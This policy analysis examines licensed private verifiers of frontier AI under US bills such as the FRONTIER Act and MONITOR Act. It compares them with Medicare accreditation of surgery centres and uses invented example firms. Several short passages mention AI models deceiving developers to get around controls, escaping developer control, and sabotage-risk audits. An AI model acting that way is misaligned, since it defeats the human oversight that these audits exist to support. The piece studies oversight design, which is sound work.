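CMS avoided about 600 inspections a year by approving four accreditors and rechecking 67 of their surveys. An AI regulator would avoid 12 inspections a year, but would have to license four accreditors and monitor their finances, conflicts of interest and security. Overall, it would have two fewer organisations to supervise.

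At the surgery centre rate, the government would recheck each AI accreditor's work about once every three years and learn almost nothing about its quality. Even 17 rechecks per accreditor were too few for surgery centres, and the regulator would have to repeat every AI assessment for more than five years to reach that number. Doing so would take about as much work as inspecting the developers itself.

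Delegation could reduce the staff a regulator needs by more than it reduces the number of organisations it oversees, because reviewing a good assessment takes less work than producing one. But the reviewers would need much the same rare skills as the assessors. Hadfield and Clark accept that a government would still have to hire technical experts to oversee private regulators, so delegation would reduce the recruitment problem but not remove it.

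Ball argues that policy should focus on frontier AI partly because so few companies build it that the law can follow what they do without a massive increase in the state's capacity. He makes this point for another purpose, but it weakens the case for delegation. If he is right, the government needs intermediaries less for these companies than for almost any other industry.

Having few developers also weakens competition. Losing Tarrow Creek would barely affect AAAHC, which has more than a thousand deemed centres. An AI accreditor with two clients would lose half its income if one left, and an accreditor with only one client would lose all of it. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers, since each private regulator needs several clients. Six developers would be better, but still too few to give four accreditors two clients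 each.

The argument is stronger if the system covers more companies. *Both eyes open* assumes there will be far fewer regulators than AI companies, but adds that this depends on whether the market includes a wide range of AI companies or only the few that build general-purpose systems. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to assess not only organisations that build AI but also those that use it, such as a company that sells schools a tutor based on someone else's model. There could be thousands of these organisations, and a regulator could supervise a few accreditors far more easily than it could inspect every organisation itself.

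Fathom, the leading campaigner for IVOs, comes close to the same conclusion. It wants a growing number of IVOs for both kinds of harm, but it concedes that a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one", which would cover catastrophic risks from frontier models. It also treats the choice between a single IVO and several as an open question.

### Answering for outcomes

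Fathom's case for competition depends on verifiers facing consequences for bad work. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. The idea is that inspectors who are accountable only for following a procedure will follow it even when it is useless. Making them accountable for results gives them a reason to find better methods, without the government needing to know those methods in advance.

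Comparing the safety records of different IVOs' clients could work well for harms that happen often. If a chatbot company has millions of users, a government can count how many receive dangerous medical advice. A careless IVO's clients would soon have worse figures than its rivals', although the government would have to allow for some clients being riskier to begin with.

Judging verifiers by their track records works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a verifier is so careless that each of its two clients has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. That risk would be appalling, but the verifier would still have an 82% chance of a perfect record after five years. Meanwhile, it might have won clients from stricter rivals because it was cheaper and easier to satisfy.

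Waiting longer doesn't help much. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe at a typical developer is below 1% a year, a regulator would need to see about 300 developer-years without one. Six developers would take about 50 years to accumulate that record, and their models at the end would have little in common with those at the start. The regulator could revoke a verifier's licence after a catastrophe, but by then the people the licence was supposed to protect would have died.

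In Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models, the government wants to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, so it licenses private companies to try to get dangerous help out of the models. A government panel of experts judges each company without waiting to count attacks. It decides whether the company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to the best known methods of misuse. The panel also decides what "high confidence" and "not vulnerable" mean, and changes its interpretation as it learns.

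That is a sensible way to run a licensing scheme, but it gives up most of the advantages of judging verifiers by outcomes. The panel must assess the quality of the verifier's methods, which takes expertise the government was supposed to be short of. It must also decide how safe is safe enough, with no record of past catastrophes to guide it.

A regulator could instead measure events more common than catastrophes. Clark and Hadfield suggest that government testers try to break into drone systems that a private regulator oversees. For AI, the testers could attack the safeguards on every model that an IVO had passed and record how often they got through. They could make hundreds of attempts a year, so they might identify a careless IVO within months. This would be a kind of validation survey, and the testers would have to be at least as skilled as the attackers they imitated. The regulator would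 learn much less about whether a model might escape its developer's control, because that danger doesn't depend on an outsider getting past a filter.

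## How close do current US laws and bills come to this system?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill Congress has not passed, comes closest to the surgery centre system. It would give AI developers a federal regulator and licensed, competing private inspectors, but a developer that failed its inspection could usually keep selling its models. Illinois has enacted a law requiring yearly audits starting in 2028. The first audits will probably take place under a voluntary White House accord, which has the loosest rules of the three.

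### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two representatives wanted more uniform rules across the country and argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

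The first title of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* dealt with frontier AI and would have given a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office describes CAISI's job as developing voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security. The draft already included IVOs.

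The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the Commerce Department parts in response to comments, according to a release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. The result was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July.

Some of the changes brought the bill closer to existing state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists differences between the June draft and two of those laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Three of the differences had gone by July:

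- The draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. The July bill defines a frontier developer by computing power alone, so it would also cover a start-up that trained a huge model before earning anything.
- The draft did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident, and the July bill does. This makes the bill narrower, because it excludes a series of smaller harms that add up to the same total.
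- The draft's list of reportable incidents did not include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and the July bill's list does.

### Licensing the inspectors

Under the July text introduced in the U.S. House, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post with the role that CMS has for surgery centres. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write rules on the minimum contents of a frontier AI framework, the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and how large a change to a model or framework must be before it triggers new duties.

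This rulemaking power covers most of what a multi-accreditor system depends on, though *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) calls it "narrow". The timetable looks optimistic. CMS took 28 months to go from its proposed rule on accreditors to the final one, even with decades of experience and an existing staff. The Under Secretary would have neither, and would still have to take public comment on each rule.

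*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for creating this office in a single line of its definitions, although almost everything else in the bill relies on it. The bill is also vague about the office's funding. Fees from large developers would cover a yearly registration scheme but not the supervision of IVOs, which would presumably depend on what Congress chose to spend each year. A regulator with too few staff would have trouble judging whether a well-written application was actually good.

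An organisation that wants to become an IVO would submit a plan, much as AAAHC submits its standards and procedures to CMS. The plan would cover:

- how it intends to assess developers, using metrics that it proposes itself;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them;
- how its methods would keep up with changes in the technology;
- who would do the work, including subcontractors, and what qualifies them.

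The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, could advise on these decisions. The bill doesn't set a minimum or maximum number of IVOs. An applicant wouldn't need existing clients, so a newcomer would avoid the problem that AAAHC raised about CMS's five-facility rule.

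The phrase "independent of the AI industry" could be hard to apply. An IVO's income would come from developers, and many of the people who can assess a frontier model have worked at a company that builds one. A strict interpretation might disqualify almost everyone, while a loose one would let in firms that hope to win other business from the same clients. The bill leaves the details to the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules, which must at least require IVOs to disclose their funding and review their own staff for conflicts.

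Those rules would also have to address fees, because the bill bans payment by results for compliance auditors but doesn't repeat that ban in its section on IVOs.

An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment, which would help with the shortage of specialists. Specialist subcontractors would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report.

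### An assessment, step by step

Suppose Quillmoor, the invented developer that kept its promises but tested its models badly, counts as a very large developer. It must then hire a licensed IVO, and it picks Pellworth, another invented firm.

Pellworth can ask for unredacted documents, records, systems, staff interviews and anything else reasonably necessary for its work, and Quillmoor must provide them promptly. Quillmoor may impose security precautions only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Pellworth's report must describe any material limit on its access. If Quillmoor refuses access, it risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. This is roughly as strong as surveyors' access to a surgery centre, except that Pellworth must ask first and so can't arrive unannounced.

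Pellworth's work also covers models that Quillmoor uses only internally, so Pellworth would find the stronger, untested model that Quillmoor's engineers have used for five months.

Pellworth decides how often to report, based on the risks, but it must do so at least every six months. It then follows a fixed timetable:

1. Pellworth sends its report to the Under Secretary and Quillmoor at the same time. The report lists deficiencies and recommended corrections, and a senior member of Pellworth's staff signs it.
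2. Within 14 days, Quillmoor tells Pellworth what it has done or intends to do about each recommendation.
3. Within another seven days, Pellworth gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Quillmoor sends the Under Secretary its response, including Pellworth's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

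If Pellworth learns something between reports that overturns an earlier finding, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report. This timetable is much tighter than the one for surgery centres, where an accreditor might not return for three years. AI audits need the tighter timetable because a developer can replace a model several times in that period.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble the plan of correction that Tarrow Creek had to write. The main difference is what happens if the problem isn't fixed. If Tarrow Creek keeps failing a federal condition, CMS can stop its Medicare payments. Suppose Quillmoor replies that it will keep its undergraduate biology questions because harder ones would delay its next release. Pellworth gives Quillmoor a signed opinion that this is inadequate, and Quillmoor passes it on to the Under Secretary as required. Quillmoor has answered on time, given full access and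 told the truth, so it faces no fine under section 5, the part of the bill on IVOs.

The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a weak biology test probably isn't one. Such an order would be harsher than anything CMS can do to a surgery centre, because it could stop Quillmoor from developing a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. The bill offers little except publicity between a critical report and an emergency order. The Under Secretary's rules might add something, since they must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

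Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made a similar criticism of the July bill. It objected that developers themselves would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of releasing a dangerous model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. ARI approved of the bill's provision letting the government halt a model later.

The bill penalises broken promises more heavily than inadequate ones. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million a day for a breach. If Quillmoor promised a demanding biology test and skipped it, the attorney general could seek a fine, but if it promised an easy test and ran it every time, Pellworth could only criticise it. Quillmoor therefore has a reason to promise as little as the Under Secretary's minimum requirements allow.

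Fathom praised the bill for setting one public standard and holding both developers and verifiers accountable to it. The bill does hold verifiers accountable, since they could lose their licences, but Fathom overstates how accountable it makes developers.

### Checking the IVOs

The bill's nearest equivalent to a validation survey is an ad hoc assessment. The Under Secretary could order one at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, to check whether a developer had made corrections, or to look into a change in risk after an incident. The Under Secretary could direct the order to the developer, which would have to obtain an assessment, or directly to a licensed IVO.

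This power is useful, but the regulator could easily leave it unused. The bill sets no minimum number of rechecks and does not require random selection or a published error rate like CMS's disparity rate. A regulator short of staff might order ad hoc assessments only after something had gone wrong. Like complaint inspections of surgery centres, those assessments would show little about an IVO's usual work.

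Private IVOs would also do the rechecking. CMS used state agencies, which did not compete with the accreditors. If the Under Secretary asked one of Pellworth's rivals to repeat Pellworth's assessment, the rival might find fault to damage Pellworth, or go easy on Quillmoor, hoping to win it as a client. It is hard to guess which would happen more often.

The bill lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence:

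- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it fails to meet its other duties under section 5.

The fourth ground comes closest to making verifiers answer for outcomes. An IVO would have a defence if it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and could show that the developer's failure to make the correction was to blame. This should make IVOs stricter, because Pellworth's safest course is to write down every serious problem it finds. It might also encourage reports so full of minor recommendations that the important ones are hard to spot. Pellworth would also still risk losing Quillmoor's business to another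 IVO if it were too strict.

CMS's system, where techniques change slowly, has no close equivalent to revoking a licence for obsolete methods. The rule seems sensible for AI, but an IVO might have to rebuild its methods every year to keep its licence, and investors may not want to fund a business that could lose its licence when a new model comes out.

CMS can put an accreditor on probation before withdrawing approval, and it gives the accreditor's clients time to apply elsewhere. Section 5 has no probation period for IVOs and no grace period for their clients. Rules about corrective action could provide a milder step than revocation. Without such a step, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence when only two or three IVOs exist, because several developers might suddenly need assessments from the remaining firms.

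### Legal immunity and the market report

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products in public-health emergencies. A victim would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the regulator's rules could not be liable for wilful misconduct.

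Suppose Pellworth carelessly overlooks a weakness in Quillmoor's model, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network. Patients die, and the network loses $2 billion. The families could not sue Pellworth for negligence. The network could not sue Pellworth even for deliberate misconduct, because the exception doesn't cover financial loss.

Without this immunity there might be no IVOs, because a firm with fees of a few million dollars couldn't pay damages for a billion-dollar catastrophe, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. But the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that could make a verifier careful when its clients prefer leniency. The bill removes almost all of that threat and leaves licensing as the main check on verifiers. Congress could have kept some of the incentive by capping damages instead.

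The immunity covers the IVO, and this part of the bill does not extend it to the developer. A firm that did only the yearly compliance audit would not have it either.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they can meet demand, what keeps competitors out, and how independent they are from the industry. Reports like these might have exposed the Joint Commission's dominance of hospital accreditation well before Congress acted on it. But the bill doesn't tell the GAO to measure how accurate the IVOs are. The GAO measured the Joint Commission's accuracy in 2004 using hundreds of state inspections. With few ad hoc assessments of IVOs' work, it would have little data for a similar study.

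### When the assessments would start

A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client. The Under Secretary has a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for issuing a licence. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

If Congress enacts the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules will be due in late August. If the first licence then takes the full 210 days that CMS has for an application, it would be issued in late March 2028. Quillmoor would have until late March 2029 to hire Pellworth, and the first report could come as late as September 2029, more than two and a half years after enactment. The Under Secretary and the companies could all move faster.

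### Compliance audits without a licence

Very large developers would need a yearly compliance audit as well as an IVO's assessment. The audit firm would not need a licence, but it would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and would have to follow generally accepted auditing practice. In effect, the developer would decide whether a firm meets this test when hiring it, though a court might disagree after the audit is over.

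The auditor gets broad access to records, staff and systems, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The bill requires such restrictions to be narrowly tailored when they apply to an IVO, but not when they apply to an auditor. An auditor who can't take notes on 300 pages of test results will struggle to write the detailed assessment of internal controls that the bill requires.

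The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest and name everyone who worked on it. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Readers could therefore compare auditors' methods, which surgery patients can rarely do.

The timing here is also slightly odd, because existing large developers would have a year from enactment both to publish their frameworks and to hire someone to audit compliance with them. A developer that used the whole year would give its first auditor a framework it had only just published.

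### Trahan's revised bill

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised to release the full text later, according to a news release on Targeted News Service. The licensing details above come from the July version and may change.

The clearest change concerns state law. The July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and ARI complained that this restriction had no end date. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, and they call this shift in several bills remarkable. A state could therefore require a developer to do more than the federal IVO system does.

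The change may have lost the bill some Republican support. Obernolte, who introduced the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three serious proposals in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. The lack of such standards is still the most important difference between the bill and the surgery centre system.

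Unless H.R. 9925 passes in the next few weeks, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of an AI safety package, according to his release on Targeted News Service. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and have IVOs do the checking. But it would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

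The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release is closer to the surgery centre system than anything in the FRONTIER Act. Tarrow Creek could not receive Medicare payments until CMS had accepted AAAHC's recommendation. Under the MONITOR Act, Quillmoor similarly could not release a model until the government had approved it, so a bad finding could cost it money even if no catastrophe were imminent.

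The same feature would put more pressure on the inspectors. A surgery centre waiting for its first survey loses some weeks of Medicare income, but a frontier developer waiting for approval could lose its lead over a competitor. The developer would value speed at least as much as leniency, and an IVO might offer both by testing less. Whether IVOs did this would depend largely on how carefully the regulator read their findings before approving a release.

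The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, so it is further from the surgery centre system.

### State laws and bills

Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires yearly audits that will resemble the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, but it has nothing like the IVO's adequacy assessment. No Illinois agency appears to approve auditors the way CMS approves accreditors. If a developer hires a weak auditor, the state may find out only by reading the report closely or after an accident.

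Other states are closer to the surgery centre model in their control over verifiers, but further from it in the incentives they offer. Connecticut has an IVO pilot, and California's SB 813 concerns a voluntary system in which the state would designate IVOs. Designation gives the state some control over who may call itself a verifier. But surgery centres can use accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments, and a voluntary AI system needs some other incentive. The usual suggestion is protection from lawsuits, though government contracts or cheaper insurance might also work.

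California's AB 1405 takes the simpler approach of a registry of AI auditors. A registry would help developers and journalists see who works in the field, and it could give the public somewhere to send complaints. But registration isn't the same as approval, because an incompetent firm can register as easily as a good one unless someone tests the applicants.

New York has pending bills on independent verifiers. Virginia ordered a study first, due in November 2026. That is cautious but fairly sensible, given how little evidence there is about AI auditing.

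If several states approved auditors under different rules, an auditor might need a licence in each, and a developer might face several inspections of the same model. That would be expensive because so few people can do the work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have limited the problem by blocking new state audit laws. Under the revised version, states could avoid it by accepting a federal IVO's report, just as some states license surgery centres on the basis of AAAHC accreditation.

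### The White House accord

All of these audits are at least a year away, but the six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September agreed on 3 December to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues attribute this deadline to the SI Force, a White House body that oversees the commitments.

The companies therefore have four weeks to find and hire an auditor. CMS allows itself 210 days to decide whether an accreditor is fit to inspect surgery centres. Moving quickly has some value, because a mediocre audit in early 2027 could reveal problems that a better one in 2029 would reveal too late. But companies in a hurry will probably hire firms they already know, which may include firms that sell them other services.

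Nobody has to approve the auditors, and the accord doesn't define who is qualified or independent enough, as Desai complained. A company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring a large accounting firm that has never tested a model, or a small research group that depends on that company for access to models. Both might do useful work, but their reports would be very different.

The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty. The companies' minimum internal standards are due on 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could agree on the scope and price of an audit before deciding what the auditor would check. It could also write the standards with the auditor's help, which would put the auditor in much the same position as an accreditor that sells a mock survey and then carries out the real one.

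The accord may still lead to something better, but only if the companies or the White House publish the audit results. Those results would show how long the work takes, what access auditors need and which methods produce useful findings. An Under Secretary would need to know all of this to write licensing rules in 180 days.

The table compares the arrangements that provide for private auditors to inspect a developer as a whole. The FRONTIER Act entries follow the July text.

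| System | Who approves auditors | Who chooses them | Standard | How often | Who rechecks | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare surgery centres | CMS | The centre | Federal Conditions for Coverage, plus the accreditor's own additions | At least every 36 months | States until 2020; government observers in future | Correction, or loss of Medicare payment |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer | Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation | At least every six months | Another assessment, if the Under Secretary orders one | Published findings; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
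| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Nobody | The developer | The developer's own framework | Yearly | Nobody routinely | Published findings; possible fines for breaking the framework |
| Illinois | Apparently nobody | The developer | The developer's own standards | Yearly from 2028 | Apparently nobody | State enforcement |
| White House accord | Nobody | The company | Mainly the company's internal standards | No clear schedule | Nobody | No announced penalty |

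## Are AI safety standards definite enough to accredit against?

Of the five arrangements in that table, only the surgery centre system has a detailed government-written standard that applies to everyone. CMS needs this standard whenever it approves an accreditor, because it checks whether the accreditor's rules are at least as strict as the federal conditions.

AAAHC requires more emergency exercises than Medicare does, and CMS can easily see that this is stricter because both rules set a number of exercises. But if one AI accreditor asked a model 500 biology questions, and another gave the model to 20 novices and watched how far they got in a laboratory, neither test would be obviously stricter. A regulator without its own standard couldn't rank the two accreditors or show that either was too lenient.

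The regulator would also struggle to catch bad inspections. CMS's disparity rate counted cases where an accreditor had missed a serious deficiency, defined as a failure to meet a federal condition. If two AI assessors disagree about the same model, one may have missed something, or they may just have different ideas of what is safe.

Surgery centre accreditors compete on price, speed and how pleasant they are to deal with. They can also compete on standards, but none can go below Medicare's minimum. Without such a minimum, AI accreditors could win clients by demanding less of them, and this would be hard to prove because an undemanding method can look like an innovative one.

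### What the FRONTIER Act offers instead

Under the July bill, as introduced in the U.S. House, each would-be IVO proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods in a plan that the Under Secretary must approve. This approach makes sense because any test that Congress wrote into law would soon be out of date. But the Under Secretary can't judge whether a plan is adequate without deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and the bill's only guidance is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk.

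The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and IVOs' assessments, so there could eventually be a federal minimum. But its guidance on what those requirements should contain mostly refers to outside practices. Frameworks must explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches, the rules on assessments must take best practices into account, and compliance auditors must follow "generally accepted" best practices. CMS also relies on outside guidelines for infection control, but doctors had already written those guidelines.

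The section on emergency orders has a similar gap. Before suspending a model, the Secretary of Commerce must apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any.

Comparing benefits with risks is also a strange test of safety, because a very dangerous model can pass if it is useful enough. The test doesn't cover whether another safeguard would be worth its cost, either. A model with $20 billion of benefits and $15 billion of expected harm passes, even if a $10 million filter would halve the harm.

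Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would instead require models to meet safety standards set by the government. The same standards would apply to every developer, but officials would still have to work out what they should be. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Two honest assessors

Suppose Quillmoor builds a new model, and two IVOs assess it: Pellworth and a rival, Dunmere (also invented). They agree on nearly everything. Both expect the model to bring $4 billion of benefits over the next year. Both think the worst danger is that terrorists use it to make and release a virus that kills 50,000 people. They value each life at $10 million, so an attack would cost $500 billion. They accept the same test result, in which novices using the model completed six of the ten steps needed to make the virus.

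Pellworth and Dunmere disagree about the other four steps, which take practical laboratory skill. Pellworth thinks hardly anyone who needed help with the first six could manage the rest, but Dunmere thinks a patient group would probably complete them eventually.

| | Pellworth | Dunmere |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits over the year | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Cost of an attack | $500 billion | $500 billion |
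| Chance of an attack during the year | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected harm | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The verdict changes at a probability of 0.8%, and neither firm could prove whether the true probability is above or below that, even after several years without an attack.

Both firms have applied the bill's definition correctly and in good faith, and Quillmoor will want to hire Pellworth. Rules against conflicts of interest wouldn't help, because neither firm has one. If four honest IVOs are each as likely to underestimate a risk as to overestimate it, and their errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them underestimates it. A developer has good reason to choose that one. Over time, the more cautious firms would lose clients, leaving firms that are sincerely optimistic about risk.

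Tarrow Creek's surveyors, by contrast, never had to estimate how many patients a reused syringe would infect or compare those infections with the benefits of cataract surgery.

### Processes and thresholds

Some standards set process requirements, which are steps a company must take, such as testing a model before release and keeping the results. Others set an outcome threshold, which specifies how safe the model must be, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past its safeguards.

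Nearly all the AI safety standards that exist in late 2026 consist of process requirements. They include developers' own frameworks, state laws such as California's SB 53, and three documents that need a short introduction:

- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and private certifiers already issue certificates against it.
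- NIST AI 800-2 is guidance on testing AI models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

| Standard | What an inspector could check now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results | Whether the company chose sensible danger levels |
| California's SB 53 | Whether a large developer published a framework and reported serious incidents on time | How good the framework must be |
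| EU Code of Practice | Whether the company wrote a framework and assessed the risks that the Code names | How much risk is acceptable, which each company decides and justifies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and audited itself | How safe any particular model must be |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Whether an evaluator followed good practice in running and reporting tests | Which score should stop a release |

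The EU Code covers AI risks more broadly than company policies, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Brundage and colleagues compared them on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They judged that the Code fully covers the first three and partly covers the fourth. The two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms.

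People seem to agree more about what to look for than about how much of it to tolerate. When Brundage and colleagues checked their four categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, the only entries that didn't fit involved other kinds of AI or had done little harm.

Accrediting AI developers does not necessarily require outcome thresholds, because surgery centres are accredited with hardly any. The Conditions for Coverage set no maximum infection or death rate, and mostly specify what centres must do.

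Medical researchers have shown that clean hands and sterile instruments prevent infections, so a surveyor who sees a surgery centre's staff following an infection-control guideline has some evidence about patients' safety. But nobody has shown that AI developers who run a particular set of tests are less likely to cause a catastrophe. Although an accreditor can confirm that an AI company does what a standard requires, it can't yet be confident that this makes the company's models safe.

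Information security is probably the nearest AI equivalent of infection control. Other industries have long hired specialists to try to break into their computer systems, and an accreditor could use the same methods to check how well a developer protects its model weights. Even here, the usual methods may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and they suspect there are many similar cases the public doesn't know about.

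The White House accord is further behind. The "key areas" that the companies' new safety controls must monitor are still not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the deadlines. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so they can at least wait for a full definition.

### Four levels of assurance

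Audits also differ in how thorough they are. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
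| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; interviews with staff in several departments | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models, including their weights; the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Several million dollars a year |
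| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware at short notice | Determined deception by a company with plenty of money | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

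An AAL-1 audit of Quillmoor's released model would have a good chance of finding that users can get past its filter. It would probably miss the stronger model that engineers were using internally, because an audit at this level normally covers one system. An AAL-2 audit might find that model if the auditor happened to ask the right department. Under AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope, so Quillmoor would have to hide the model to keep it out of the audit.

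In January 2026, the best audits reached only AAL-1, and most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues counted the evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if people invested in standardising methods and protecting trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but with much less confidence.

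The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs enough access for AAL-2 and possibly for much of AAL-3. Timing would be tight, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and an IVO would have to report at least every six months. The bill would fall short of AAL-3 on independence, because Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at that level. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, because several million dollars a year is well under 1% of a very large developer's revenue.

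These levels could solve part of the regulator's ranking problem. If Dunmere works at AAL-2 and Pellworth at AAL-1, Dunmere is more thorough, whatever the two conclude. But the levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are badly inadequate. Two AAL-2 auditors could also examine the same evidence and disagree about whether the chance of an attack is 0.5% or 1.5%.

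### Getting the same result twice

A threshold is useful only if different testers get similar results, and for AI they often won't. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software around it that may, for example, let it use tools. In May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI warns that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one.

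The effect can be large. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If one mistake ends the attempt, the model completes the task only 12% of the time. If the harness detects each mistake and lets the model retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 82% of the time. A developer that treats 50% as its danger level would release the same model after the first test and hold it back after the second.

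OpenAI recommends matching the test set-up to the claim being tested. An evaluator who wants to show the most a model can do should use the strongest credible set-up, including the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, and should report what it was. This advice tends to make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving, even though OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test them. Evaluators who follow it could still honestly disagree about how capable the user is and how much money that user would spend.

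A high score shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score may only show that the evaluator didn't try hard enough. Regulators care most about low scores, because those lead to a release.

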